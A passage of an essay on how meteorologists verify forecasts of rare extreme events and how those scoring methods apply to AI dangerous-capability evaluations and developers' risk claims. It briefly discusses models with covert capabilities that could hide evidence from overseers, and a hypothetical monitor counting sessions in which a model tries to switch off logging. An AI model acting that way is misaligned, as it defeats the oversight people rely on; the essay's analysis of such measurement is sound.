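# Lessons for AI evaluation from how meteorologists verify forecasts of rare extreme events

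## How weather forecasts are checked, and what an AI capability evaluation claims

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened, using rules set in advance. Meteorologists have argued about those rules since July 1884, when a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps published a tally of his own tornado predictions. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, date the discipline from that article. Much of the argument has been about rare events, because the most damaging weather tends to have the fewest past cases.

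Companies that build AI systems have a related problem. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. They then use the results to draw conclusions about events that are rare or have never happened. Weather services have been checking their own forecasts of rare events for more than a century, and some of their methods also work for AI evaluations. How many of the methods work depends on exactly what the AI companies are claiming.

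### What makes a forecast checkable

The forecast "heavy rain is possible later this week" is too vague to score. A forecast that can be scored must specify an event, a place, a time window and a probability, such as a 30% chance that the gauge at the city airport collects more than 50 millimetres of rain between 6 a.m. on Tuesday and 6 a.m. on Wednesday. The threshold defines "heavy". The time window is just as important, because a forecast of heavy rain with no end date eventually comes true almost anywhere. A yes-or-no forecast is the same kind of forecast with a probability of 1 or 0.

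One day's weather cannot refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, because both rain and dry weather are consistent with it. Over a long series, though, rain on half the days given a 30% chance would show that the forecasts were wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so measuring it requires many cases.

Forecast checking is a cycle. The forecaster issues a forecast, someone archives it where the forecaster can't change it, instruments record the weather, and a verifier applies the score everyone agreed on beforehand. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the online guide from the World Meteorological Organization's working group on the subject, compares a forecast to an experiment, which nobody would consider complete before learning its outcome. According to the guide, verifiers want to know whether forecasts are improving, where they go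 wrong, and which of two systems is better and in what respect.

The gauges and satellites used to check forecasts have errors too, and a gauge samples only one spot in a storm. Verifiers mostly ignore this, which does little harm when observation errors are much smaller than forecast errors. Rare events also provide only small samples, and for these the working group advises putting error bounds on the scores.

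### Three senses of a good forecast

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. Quality is how closely it matches what happened. Value is the benefit someone gets by using it to make a decision.

A forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 10% but announces 40%, to avoid blame for a missed storm, fails on consistency. Outsiders will have trouble detecting this because archives don't record what forecasters believed. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used Murphy's scheme in their own study of forecasts but had to leave out consistency. Meteorologists mainly address the problem indirectly, by choosing proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

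A forecast can easily be high in quality but low in value, or the reverse. The working group's example of the first is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. In its example of the second, a model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region and storms do develop there, but not at the locations the model predicted. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but it would still be useful to a forecaster writing the public bulletin. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing what users decide. Murphy also noted that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that a higher score on one aspect of quality need not mean a more useful forecast.

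The three senses conflict in forecasts of fog at an airport. A miss there is expensive, so the working group allows that deliberately forecasting fog too often may be justified, even if it causes many false alarms. Doing so makes the forecasts more valuable but less consistent. The airport could get the same protection if the forecaster gave an honest estimate, such as 15%, and the airport acted on any estimate of 10% or more. This keeps the estimate separate from the caution, and anyone can still check the estimate afterwards.

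### Baselines and skill

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill, because some weather is easy to predict. Forecasts are therefore usually compared with a baseline, a simple rule that any serious method ought to beat. Two common baselines are climatology, the long-run average for the place and season, and persistence, which predicts no change from the latest observation. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a paper in the archive of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, also lists another office's forecasts as a usual standard. Random guessing can serve as a baseline too, but it is usually too easy to beat in meteorology, according to the older edition of the working group's guide hosted by CAWCR, an Australian research centre.

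Skill is improvement over the baseline, as a share of the improvement that was possible. Ebert and Milne give the general form, with chance as the baseline: the actual score minus the baseline score, divided by the best possible score minus the baseline score. Many scores measure error, so that the best possible value is 0, and the expression then shrinks to

skill = 1 − (score ÷ baseline score).

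If a station has gales on 10 of 100 winter days, the climatological baseline, which is the long-run average, is a 10% chance of a gale every day. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a gale counts as 1 and no gale as 0. The baseline's squared error is 0.81 on each gale day and 0.01 on each other day, so its Brier score is 0.09. A forecaster might instead give a 40% chance on 20 of the days, 8 of which bring gales, and 2.5% on the other 80, which bring the remaining 2. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.0675, and the skill is 1 − 0.0675 ÷ 0.09, or 0.25, which means the forecaster has removed a quarter of the baseline's error. A skill of 0 would mean no improvement, and a negative skill would mean that users were better off with the baseline.

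A poorly chosen baseline can make a forecaster look more skilful than they are. If a sample combines a desert station and a rainforest station, and the baseline is their joint average rain frequency, a forecaster looks skilful just for knowing which station is which. The working group warns about pooling unlike cases for this reason.

### The kinds of weather model

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and steps the equations of motion forward in time from an estimate of the present state. It can only approximate processes smaller than a grid cell, such as the convection inside a thunderstorm. Forecasters have worked this way for over half a century, gaining roughly a day of useful lead time per decade, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026). The usual benchmark is HRES, the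 single high-resolution run of the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

Small errors in the starting state grow, so a single model run doesn't show how far to trust it. An ensemble is a set of runs from slightly different starting states or model versions. If the wind exceeds a threshold in 15 of 50 runs, a forecaster can read that as a 30% probability. ECMWF's IFS ensemble is called ENS.

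Reanalysis reconstructs past weather on a regular grid, combining old observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps where there were no instruments. The standard reanalysis, ECMWF's ERA5, is used both to train AI weather models and to check them. Checking against ERA5 can favour the models trained on it, while checking against ECMWF's operational analysis can favour HRES. Weather stations are independent of both but unevenly spread. Messori and colleagues found cases where the choice of reference reversed the ranking of two models.

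An AI weather model has learned from decades of such data to predict the next state of the atmosphere without solving the equations. GraphCast (from Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and Aurora (Microsoft) each produce a single forecast. GenCast and the later WeatherNext 2, both from Google, produce ensembles. In the headline results, GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 verification targets, and GenCast beat ENS on 97.2% of 1,320. These results are based on averages over the globe and all test days, and extremes make up very little of such averages.

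Verifiers traditionally applied scores after the forecast, but many developers now train AI weather models on the same scores, so a flaw in a score carries over into the model's forecasts. Training on mean squared error, for instance, favours smooth fields with weakened peaks, because a sharp storm forecast in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the model put it and once where it struck. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), an account of a workshop of more than 200 specialists, describes a plan to compare AI and physics-based models on a shared dataset and to keep training data out of the test.

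Which kind is better can depend on the user. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison of HRES with AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, on heat, cold and wind extremes. HRES predicted more of the events, which made it more valuable to users whose protection is cheap relative to their losses. AIFS raised fewer false alarms, which suited users for whom protection is expensive.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

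Developers report their tests of a model in a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists several kinds of test for biological risk. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Uplift trials measure how much better people do with the model's help. Automated evaluations give the model fixed tasks directly.

In one of the uplift trials, on virology protocols, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card. Mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview in its agentic form. With the control group as the baseline in the meteorologists' skill formula, the best condition covered 0.41 of the 0.73 between the control group's score and a perfect score, or 56%.

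That is a real measurement, and a fairly careful one. But it is a measurement of particular participants on a particular task. The people reading a system card want to know about other people, with worse intentions, working in real laboratories, and perhaps with next year's model. Getting from the one to the other takes several further claims:

1. The model can do X.
2. In use, the model will do X at some rate.
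3. A later model will be able to do X by some date.
4. Harm will follow.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good example of how developers word their claims. Its section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) argues from eight numbered claims.

A single success proves that a model can do something. A failure proves much less, since a better prompt, better tools or more attempts might have worked. A developer who says a model cannot do a specific task therefore risks being proved wrong by a later success. Anthropic's first claim, that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to get round oversight unnoticed), is less definite. Finding such capabilities would count against the claim, but "unlikely" has no number attached, and a model with these capabilities could hide the evidence of them. Tests also become less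 informative as models improve. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quoted the company as less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once every model passes a test, the results don't show how much more the newest one can do.

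A claim that a behavior occurs **at some rate** is the closest to a weather forecast, since a widely used model produces new cases every day. The claim needs a denominator and a time window, as in "Fewer than one in 100,000 coding sessions in March will include an attempt to switch off logging, as judged by a named monitor". The headings of Anthropic's argument are instead claims like "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". That describes the model's general disposition, so counting sessions can't directly settle it. Anthropic already has a way to measure rates, since the report has an appendix on how it monitors its models' internal use.

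An AI company can be candid about a capability threshold and still be unclear about when it is met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what the company wrote about it. Anthropic first said in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on November 10, it said that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that this model had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card is about one model and the amendment is about where the research is heading. But the amendment amounts to a forecast worded as an observation, and it gives no date by which the expected speed-up should have appeared. Whether a threshold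 has already been crossed can also stay in dispute, whereas meteorologists seldom disagree for long about whether a rain gauge passed 50 millimetres. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

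The second of Anthropic's eight claims is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Expected harm is probability times size, so "low" could describe frequent small damage or a remote catastrophe, which call for different evidence. With the release of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can see that the rating rose but not by how much, whereas a forecaster who goes from 1% to 3% gives users numbers they can weigh and later score. Outsiders can examine the reasoning, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the text of the internal report, but this doesn't check the claim against outcomes.

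Stating probabilities would help less with claims about harm than with the other claims, at least at first. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1%, another puts it at 20%, and no catastrophe occurs. The first analyst gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 80%, so the result favours the first by a factor of only about 1.24. It would take about eleven such years, with nothing else changing, to favour the first analyst by ten to one.

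## Counting hits, misses and false alarms when the event is rare

Sergeant John Finley's tornado forecasts, which started the argument in 1884, covered 18 districts of the central and eastern United States from March to May. Twice a day he classed conditions in each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He counted a favourable forecast as correct if at least one funnel cloud then passed clearly inside the district. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into what meteorologists now call a contingency table:

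| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been wrong only the 51 times one occurred, for an accuracy of 98.2%. In March, only 6 of Finley's 43 tornado forecasts came true, yet his accuracy for the month was 94.3%. These figures are high because tornadoes are so rare that correct forecasts of no tornado far outnumber all other outcomes.

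### Measures that use the table better

Meteorologists have several ways to summarise the table without letting the correct negatives dominate. Here are five of them, with the values for Finley and for two forecasters who use no weather information.

| Measure | Calculation | Finley | Never warns | Always warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ all tornadoes | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ all warnings | 0.72 | undefined | 0.98 |
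| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all occasions without a tornado | 0.026 | 0 | 1 |
| Frequency bias | warnings ÷ tornadoes | 1.96 | 0 | 55 |
| Critical success index | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.02 |

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse. Finley raised a false alarm on only 2.6% of the occasions without a tornado (the rate), but 72% of his warnings were false (the ratio). An AI company that monitors its models for rare misconduct will get similar figures. Suppose 100 of a million sessions include an attempt to switch off logging, and a monitor flags 90 of those and 1% of the other sessions. The false alarm rate is 1%, but 99% of the flags are false. To find the 10 misses, someone would have to inspect sessions that the monitor didn't flag. Finley had the same problem, because he had too few reporting stations to detect every tornado.

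A frequency bias of 1.96 means that Finley warned almost twice as often as tornadoes occurred. This is typical of forecasts of severe events, because most people consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

### The replies to Finley

Two months after Finley's article, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have scored better. Gilbert thought Finley was wrong to treat "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult forecasts. He proposed the measure that meteorologists later renamed the critical success index, but he saw that its value depends on how common the event is, so he also subtracted the hits that Finley could have expected by luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 warnings issued at random would have produced about 1.8 hits. Finley's index was 28 ÷ 123, and subtracting 1.8 from the top and bottom gives 26.2 ÷ 121.2, or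 0.22. Finley had about 15 times as many hits as chance would have given him, so he had some skill.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster made some of the forecasts and a random guesser made the rest. This mixture reproduces Finley's table if the infallible forecaster's share is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, or 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. The guesser warns equally often whether or not a tornado follows, and so adds the same amount to both rates, which the subtraction removes.

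Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's skill score is the only one in the literature that is adequate for rare and severe events, partly because it penalises misses more heavily. They compare two forecasters who each get 5 events and 500 non-events right and make 6 errors. The forecaster with 1 miss and 5 false alarms has a Peirce score of 0.82, while the one with 5 misses and 1 false alarm has 0.50. The Heidke score, which also corrects for chance, is 0.62 for both.

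That's a reasonable argument for penalising misses more, but the base rate alone determines the size of the penalty. Finley's data had 54 quiet occasions for every tornado, so one miss lowers the Peirce score as much as 54 false alarms. If Finley had issued another 100 warnings and only 2 had been correct, his score would have risen slightly, from 0.523 to 0.526. Whether users would have been better off depends on what a warning costs them.

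Other participants doubted that a single number could measure the quality of forecasts. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived the Heidke score almost 40 years before Heidke did, but did not claim it had scientific value. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to look at what weather followed each kind of forecast. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's warnings and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado.

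Even with the full table, the summary figures are easy to misread. The odds of a tornado were 28 to 72 after a warning and 23 to 2,680 without one, so the odds ratio was about 45. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* wrongly describes this ratio as odds of roughly 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, when the odds were 72 to 28 against.

### Why most scores fail as events get rarer

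Finley's tornadoes had a base rate of 1.8%, and many of the events that worry people most are far rarer. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson (2011) tested the usual measures on six years of rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the hit rate and the false alarm rate both fell towards 0, and the odds ratio grew without limit.

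This is because hits usually become scarce faster than events do. If the share of all occasions that are hits is proportional to p to the power 1.2, where p is the base rate, then the hit rate (hits divided by events) is proportional to p to the power 0.2. It drops by 37% each time the event becomes ten times rarer. The table below shows this pattern for a hypothetical forecaster who always issues as many warnings as there are events. The last column is the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), one of two scores that Ferro and Stephenson designed for this problem.

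| Base rate | Accuracy | Hit rate | Critical success index | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92.6% | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 1 in 100 | 98.8% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.85% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.98% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

As the event becomes rarer, accuracy approaches 100%, and the hit rate and the critical success index approach 0. All three would approach the same values for a somewhat better or worse forecaster, so at very low base rates they are little help in judging who is better. The symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) approaches about 0.67 instead.

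It does so because it measures how fast the hit rate falls, rather than how low it has fallen. The simpler of Ferro and Stephenson's two scores, the extremal dependence index, shows how. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

EDI = (log F − log H) ÷ (log F + log H).

If the forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events, F is close to p when events are rare. The logarithm of H is then roughly 0.2 times the logarithm of F, and the score is close to (1 − 0.2) ÷ (1 + 0.2), or 0.67. Random forecasts have equal hit and false alarm rates, so they score 0. The Eskdalemuir forecasts also level off near two-thirds. SEDI adds two terms to the top and the bottom:

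SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] ÷ [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)].

The extra terms make the score the same if someone swaps the labels "event" and "non-event", and they hardly matter when events are rare.

Both scores depend only on H and F, so a stormy year doesn't change them unless the forecasting changes too. Ferro and Stephenson compare this to a medical test, whose chance of detecting a disease in a sick patient stays the same however many people fall ill. The new scores are also harder to game than an earlier one that Stephenson and others proposed in 2008, on which a forecaster could get a perfect score by always forecasting the event.

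### What SEDI cannot do

SEDI is hard to interpret unless the forecasts have little frequency bias. Finley's table gives a SEDI of 0.75, which looks excellent, but he issued almost twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes. Ferro and Stephenson recalibrate the forecasts before scoring them. If 1% of days at a station had more than 50 millimetres of rain, the verifier treats the model's own wettest 1% of days as its forecasts of the event, whatever amounts it predicted. Recalibration requires forecasts of a quantity, so it can't be applied to Finley's yes-or-no forecasts.

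Recalibration also removes the penalty for always predicting too little rain, as long as the model ranks the days correctly. But someone who reads the raw forecast still sees too little rain, and may decide not to move the car because of it. Evaluators therefore need to report the bias alongside the recalibrated score, as ECMWF has done for extreme wind.

SEDI also works poorly with small samples. It is undefined if any cell of the table is zero, so a monitor that caught all five attempts in a test would have no SEDI. Its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of events, so adding thousands of days without one barely reduces it. As events become rarer, SEDI approaches the same value for two forecasters whose hit rates fall at the same speed, even if one always has twice as many hits. *Verification of extreme events in numerical weather prediction* (Haiden, 2014) describes a sensible compromise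 of using SEDI for events that occur once or twice a year and studying the most extreme ones case by case.

### When a warning is worth acting on

None of these scores accounts for the losses from a false alarm or a miss. Murphy found that in 1884 Peirce had written down a formula for the average profit per forecast. In 1890, Nichols argued that a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast could still justify a tornado warning, because much more was at stake.

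The modern version of this idea is the cost-loss rule. Suppose that protection costs C, and that it avoids a loss of L if the event occurs. Someone who protects pays C for certain. Someone who doesn't will lose, on average, the probability of the event times L. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

probability > C ÷ L.

*GenCast* (2023) gives the example of heatwave relief supplies that cost a twentieth of the harm they would prevent. The authorities should send the supplies whenever the probability of a heatwave is above 5%, even though most of the heatwaves they prepare for may never occur.

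Finley's forecasts look better under this rule. Suppose a relief service spends C each time it prepares for a tornado and loses L each time one strikes when it hasn't prepared. Over the three months, following Finley would have cost 100C + 23L, never preparing would have cost 51L, and always preparing would have cost 2,803C. Following Finley is cheapest if C ÷ L is between 0.9% and 28%, the two percentages Köppen had worked out. A policy of never warning is more accurate than Finley's forecasts, but it doesn't reduce anyone's losses.

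*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) points out that forecasts tend to be most valuable to a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. With Finley's forecasts, that user would have got 52.3% of the saving from perfect forecasts, which equals the Peirce score. So the score that Ebert and Milne favour can also be read as the value of the forecasts to that user. A user with a different ratio might rank two forecasters in the opposite order from the Peirce score.

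A probability forecast suits more users than a yes-or-no forecast, because each user can choose their own threshold for acting. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single forecast with an ensemble for unusually warm conditions one day ahead. The single forecast was worth using for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. Published figures like these can be optimistic. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates six-hour rainfall forecasts, gives each user the threshold that worked best in the test, but a real user has to choose one beforehand.

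### Why two users can prefer different models

Suppose that 100 damaging storms occur over several years. Model A predicts 80 of them and raises 300 false alarms, while model B predicts 60 and raises 100. If protection costs C per warning and each unprotected storm causes a loss of L, following A costs 380C + 20L and following B costs 160C + 40L. For a farmer with L = $100 and C = $5, A is cheaper, at $3,900 against $4,800. If C rises to $20, B is cheaper, at $7,200 against $9,600. Only 20 of A's 220 extra warnings, or about 9%, are hits, so they are worth having only for someone whose cost-loss ratio (C/L) is below about 9%.

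The earlier comparison of HRES and AIFS is a real example of this pattern, with HRES as model A and AIFS as model B. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) found it in some southern European cities. Gascon (2026) also found considerably fewer false alarms from AIFS in a comparison of winter forecasts. But according to Messori and colleagues, the preferred model in the cost-loss study changed with the place and the type of weather, so the AI model isn't always the better choice when protection is expensive.

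The simple cost-loss rule treats each decision as separate. Olivetti and colleagues added penalties for losses that build up over consecutive misses and for the loss of users' trust after repeated false alarms. With these penalties, the conclusions were often substantially different from those based on forecast skill alone.

### Declaring a capability threshold reached as a precaution

AI developers sometimes follow Nichols's advice and warn at a low probability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry,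 although it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same precaution over cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Anthropic's November 2026 declaration about AI-assisted research was also a warning issued without conclusive evidence.

The cost-loss rule can justify such warnings. If safeguards cost a company $10 million and would avoid a loss of $1 billion, the company should apply them whenever the chance that they are needed is above 1%. If it acted every time that chance was 2%, its false alarm ratio would be about 98%, but this would not be a sign of bad judgement. Because these announcements didn't come with probabilities, outsiders can't distinguish a well-judged 2% warning from a careless one.

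There seems to be no public tally of how such declarations turned out. Anthropic called its step provisional and said it might relax the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. Such a conclusion would have amounted to recording a false alarm. But both companies soon released stronger models under similar safeguards, so they had little practical reason to go back and determine whether the earlier models had met the threshold.

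A tally of hits, misses and false alarms should be based on whether the model had the capability, rather than whether harm followed. Successful safeguards prevent the harm, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm. They don't remove the capability, so researchers could still test for it later with the safeguards off. The tally would also need to include models that developers declared safe, because any later found to be above the threshold would be a miss.

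Even a complete tally would contain few independent events. If one model crosses a threshold, its more capable successors will probably be above it too, so ten correct declarations in a row might represent only one event.

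## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

People who act at different thresholds all need the forecaster's real estimate, but a badly chosen score can reward forecasters for hiding it. Suppose a weather service penalises forecasters by the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a storm counts as 1 and no storm as 0. A forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 30%, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Saying 0% lowers the expected penalty to 0.30. Under this score, forecasters do best by stating 0% for any storm they think is less likely than not.

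A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if reporting any other probability gives a worse expected score.

### Three proper scores

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the one they state. The score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects

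p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is 0 only when q equals p. The expected penalty for misstating a belief is therefore the squared difference between q and p.

The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so this score is strictly proper too. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

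Accuracy is not a strictly proper score, because it counts a forecast as right whenever the stated probability was on the correct side of 50%. A forecaster who believes 10% can therefore report 0.1% without lowering their score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that several studies of language models as forecasters still report accuracy. They consider it useful as a sanity check, but never as the main measure.

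Forecasts of an amount, such as millimetres of rain, need a score for a whole distribution. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability of z millimetres or less, and y is the amount that fell, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event "no more than z millimetres". The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds, and it is proper because each of them is.

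For example, suppose an ensemble of three runs predicts 10, 20 and 60 millimetres, and the gauge collects 30. The ensemble's probability of "no more than z" is 1/3 for z between 10 and 20 millimetres and 2/3 for z between 20 and 60. The CRPS is 10 × (1/3)² + 10 × (2/3)² + 30 × (1/3)², or about 8.9 millimetres. For a single forecast value, the CRPS is the size of the error.

All proper scores reward the same honest probability, but they penalise departures from it differently, which matters when developers train models on them. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast real events, using five different proper scores as the reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error.

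### Very small probabilities

The choice of score also matters when probabilities are tiny, as they often are for catastrophic events. Here are the penalties for a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 and one who says 1 in 1,000,000.

| | Says 1 in 1,000 | Says 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no event | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 |
| Brier score, event | 0.998 | 0.999998 |
| Logarithmic score, no event | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
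| Logarithmic score, event | 6.9 | 13.8 |

If the event doesn't happen, the two forecasters score almost the same under either rule. If it does, the logarithmic penalty is twice as large for the one who said 1 in 1,000,000 as for the one who said 1 in 1,000, but their Brier scores are still almost equal. Suppose the event happens once in 1,000 cases, as the first forecaster expected. The second forecaster's probability was then too low by a factor of 1,000, but their total Brier scores are 0.999 and 1.000, while their total logarithmic scores are 7.9 and 13.8.

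Rare events also have little influence on an average Brier score that mixes them with common ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly, but only gives the base rate for the common ones, scores 0.125. One who only gives the base rate for the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the common ones, averages about 0.10 and appears better. Reporting skill separately for each group would avoid this, because the first forecaster would have a skill of 1 on the rare events and the second a skill of 0.

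A Brier score for one threshold can fail to penalise serious errors beyond it. Forecasts of 20,000 and 10 million cases of a disease get the same Brier score for "more than 10,000 cases". Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 language models to forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury in a strategy game. For the most distant forecasts, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions scored with the Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.45) but worse on full distributions scored with the CRPS (−0.42). The more capable models detected growth and raised their upper estimates to match, so those estimates were far too high when the growth stopped.

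In simulated epidemics with exponential growth, the correlation under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was −0.62. It was 0.61 in a control with linear growth and similar crashes, so the crashes alone don't explain the result. But the CRPS is measured in the units of the quantity being forecast, so a few forecasts with very large errors can dominate an average. Whether they should dominate it depends on how much those errors would harm the user.

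### The forecaster's dilemma

If people check forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy for a forecaster is to predict disaster every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with the praise for economists who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and the prosecutions that followed the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the earthquake. The scientists were later acquitted.

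Suppose there are 20 storms in 1,000 days. Forecaster A says 90% every day. Forecaster B says 50% on 30 days, which include 15 of the storms, and 0.5% on the other 970, which include the remaining 5. Their average Brier scores are:

| | Storm days only | All days |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.01 | 0.794 |
| Forecaster B | 0.435 | 0.0125 |

On storm days, A looks far better because B gave five of the storms almost no chance. Over all days, a baseline that always forecasts 2% scores 0.0196. B does better than that, and A does about 40 times worse.

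Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with full probability distributions. One forecaster issued the best possible forecast, and an "extremist" shifted that forecast upwards by a large fixed amount. The average CRPS over all cases was 0.46 for the best forecast and 2.05 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 0.96 for the best forecast and 0.79 for the extremist. The reversal disappeared when the outcome was highly predictable, because the best forecast was then close to the truth even in extreme cases.

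They also tested four models of US inflation between 1985 and 2011. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, every model seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter. This is implausible, since a forecaster knows more about the current quarter.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A verifier might try to keep all the days but count the storm days ten times as heavily. A forecaster who believes the chance is p then expects a penalty of 10p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest at

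q = 10p ÷ (10p + 1 − p).

A forecaster who believes the probability is 2% should therefore report 17%. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that, in general, multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Forecasters then do best if they multiply their distribution by the same weight. In the extreme case, where the quiet days are discarded altogether, the best forecast is always 100%.

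Selecting cases by what the forecasters predicted doesn't solve the problem either. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two rainfall systems, A and B, where B's developers see A's forecast before issuing their own. If the agency scores only the hours when at least one system predicts 20 millimetres or more, B's developers can forecast exactly 20 whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. They can still manipulate the selection if the agency also scores the hours when 20 millimetres fell. If only A's forecasts determine the selection, B's developers have no reason to cheat, but A's developers can keep every forecast below 20 to prevent any comparison. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, note that one comparison of AI and physics-based models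 on record-breaking weather selected cases by forecast or observation to try to avoid the dilemma.

The solution is to attach the weight to the threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

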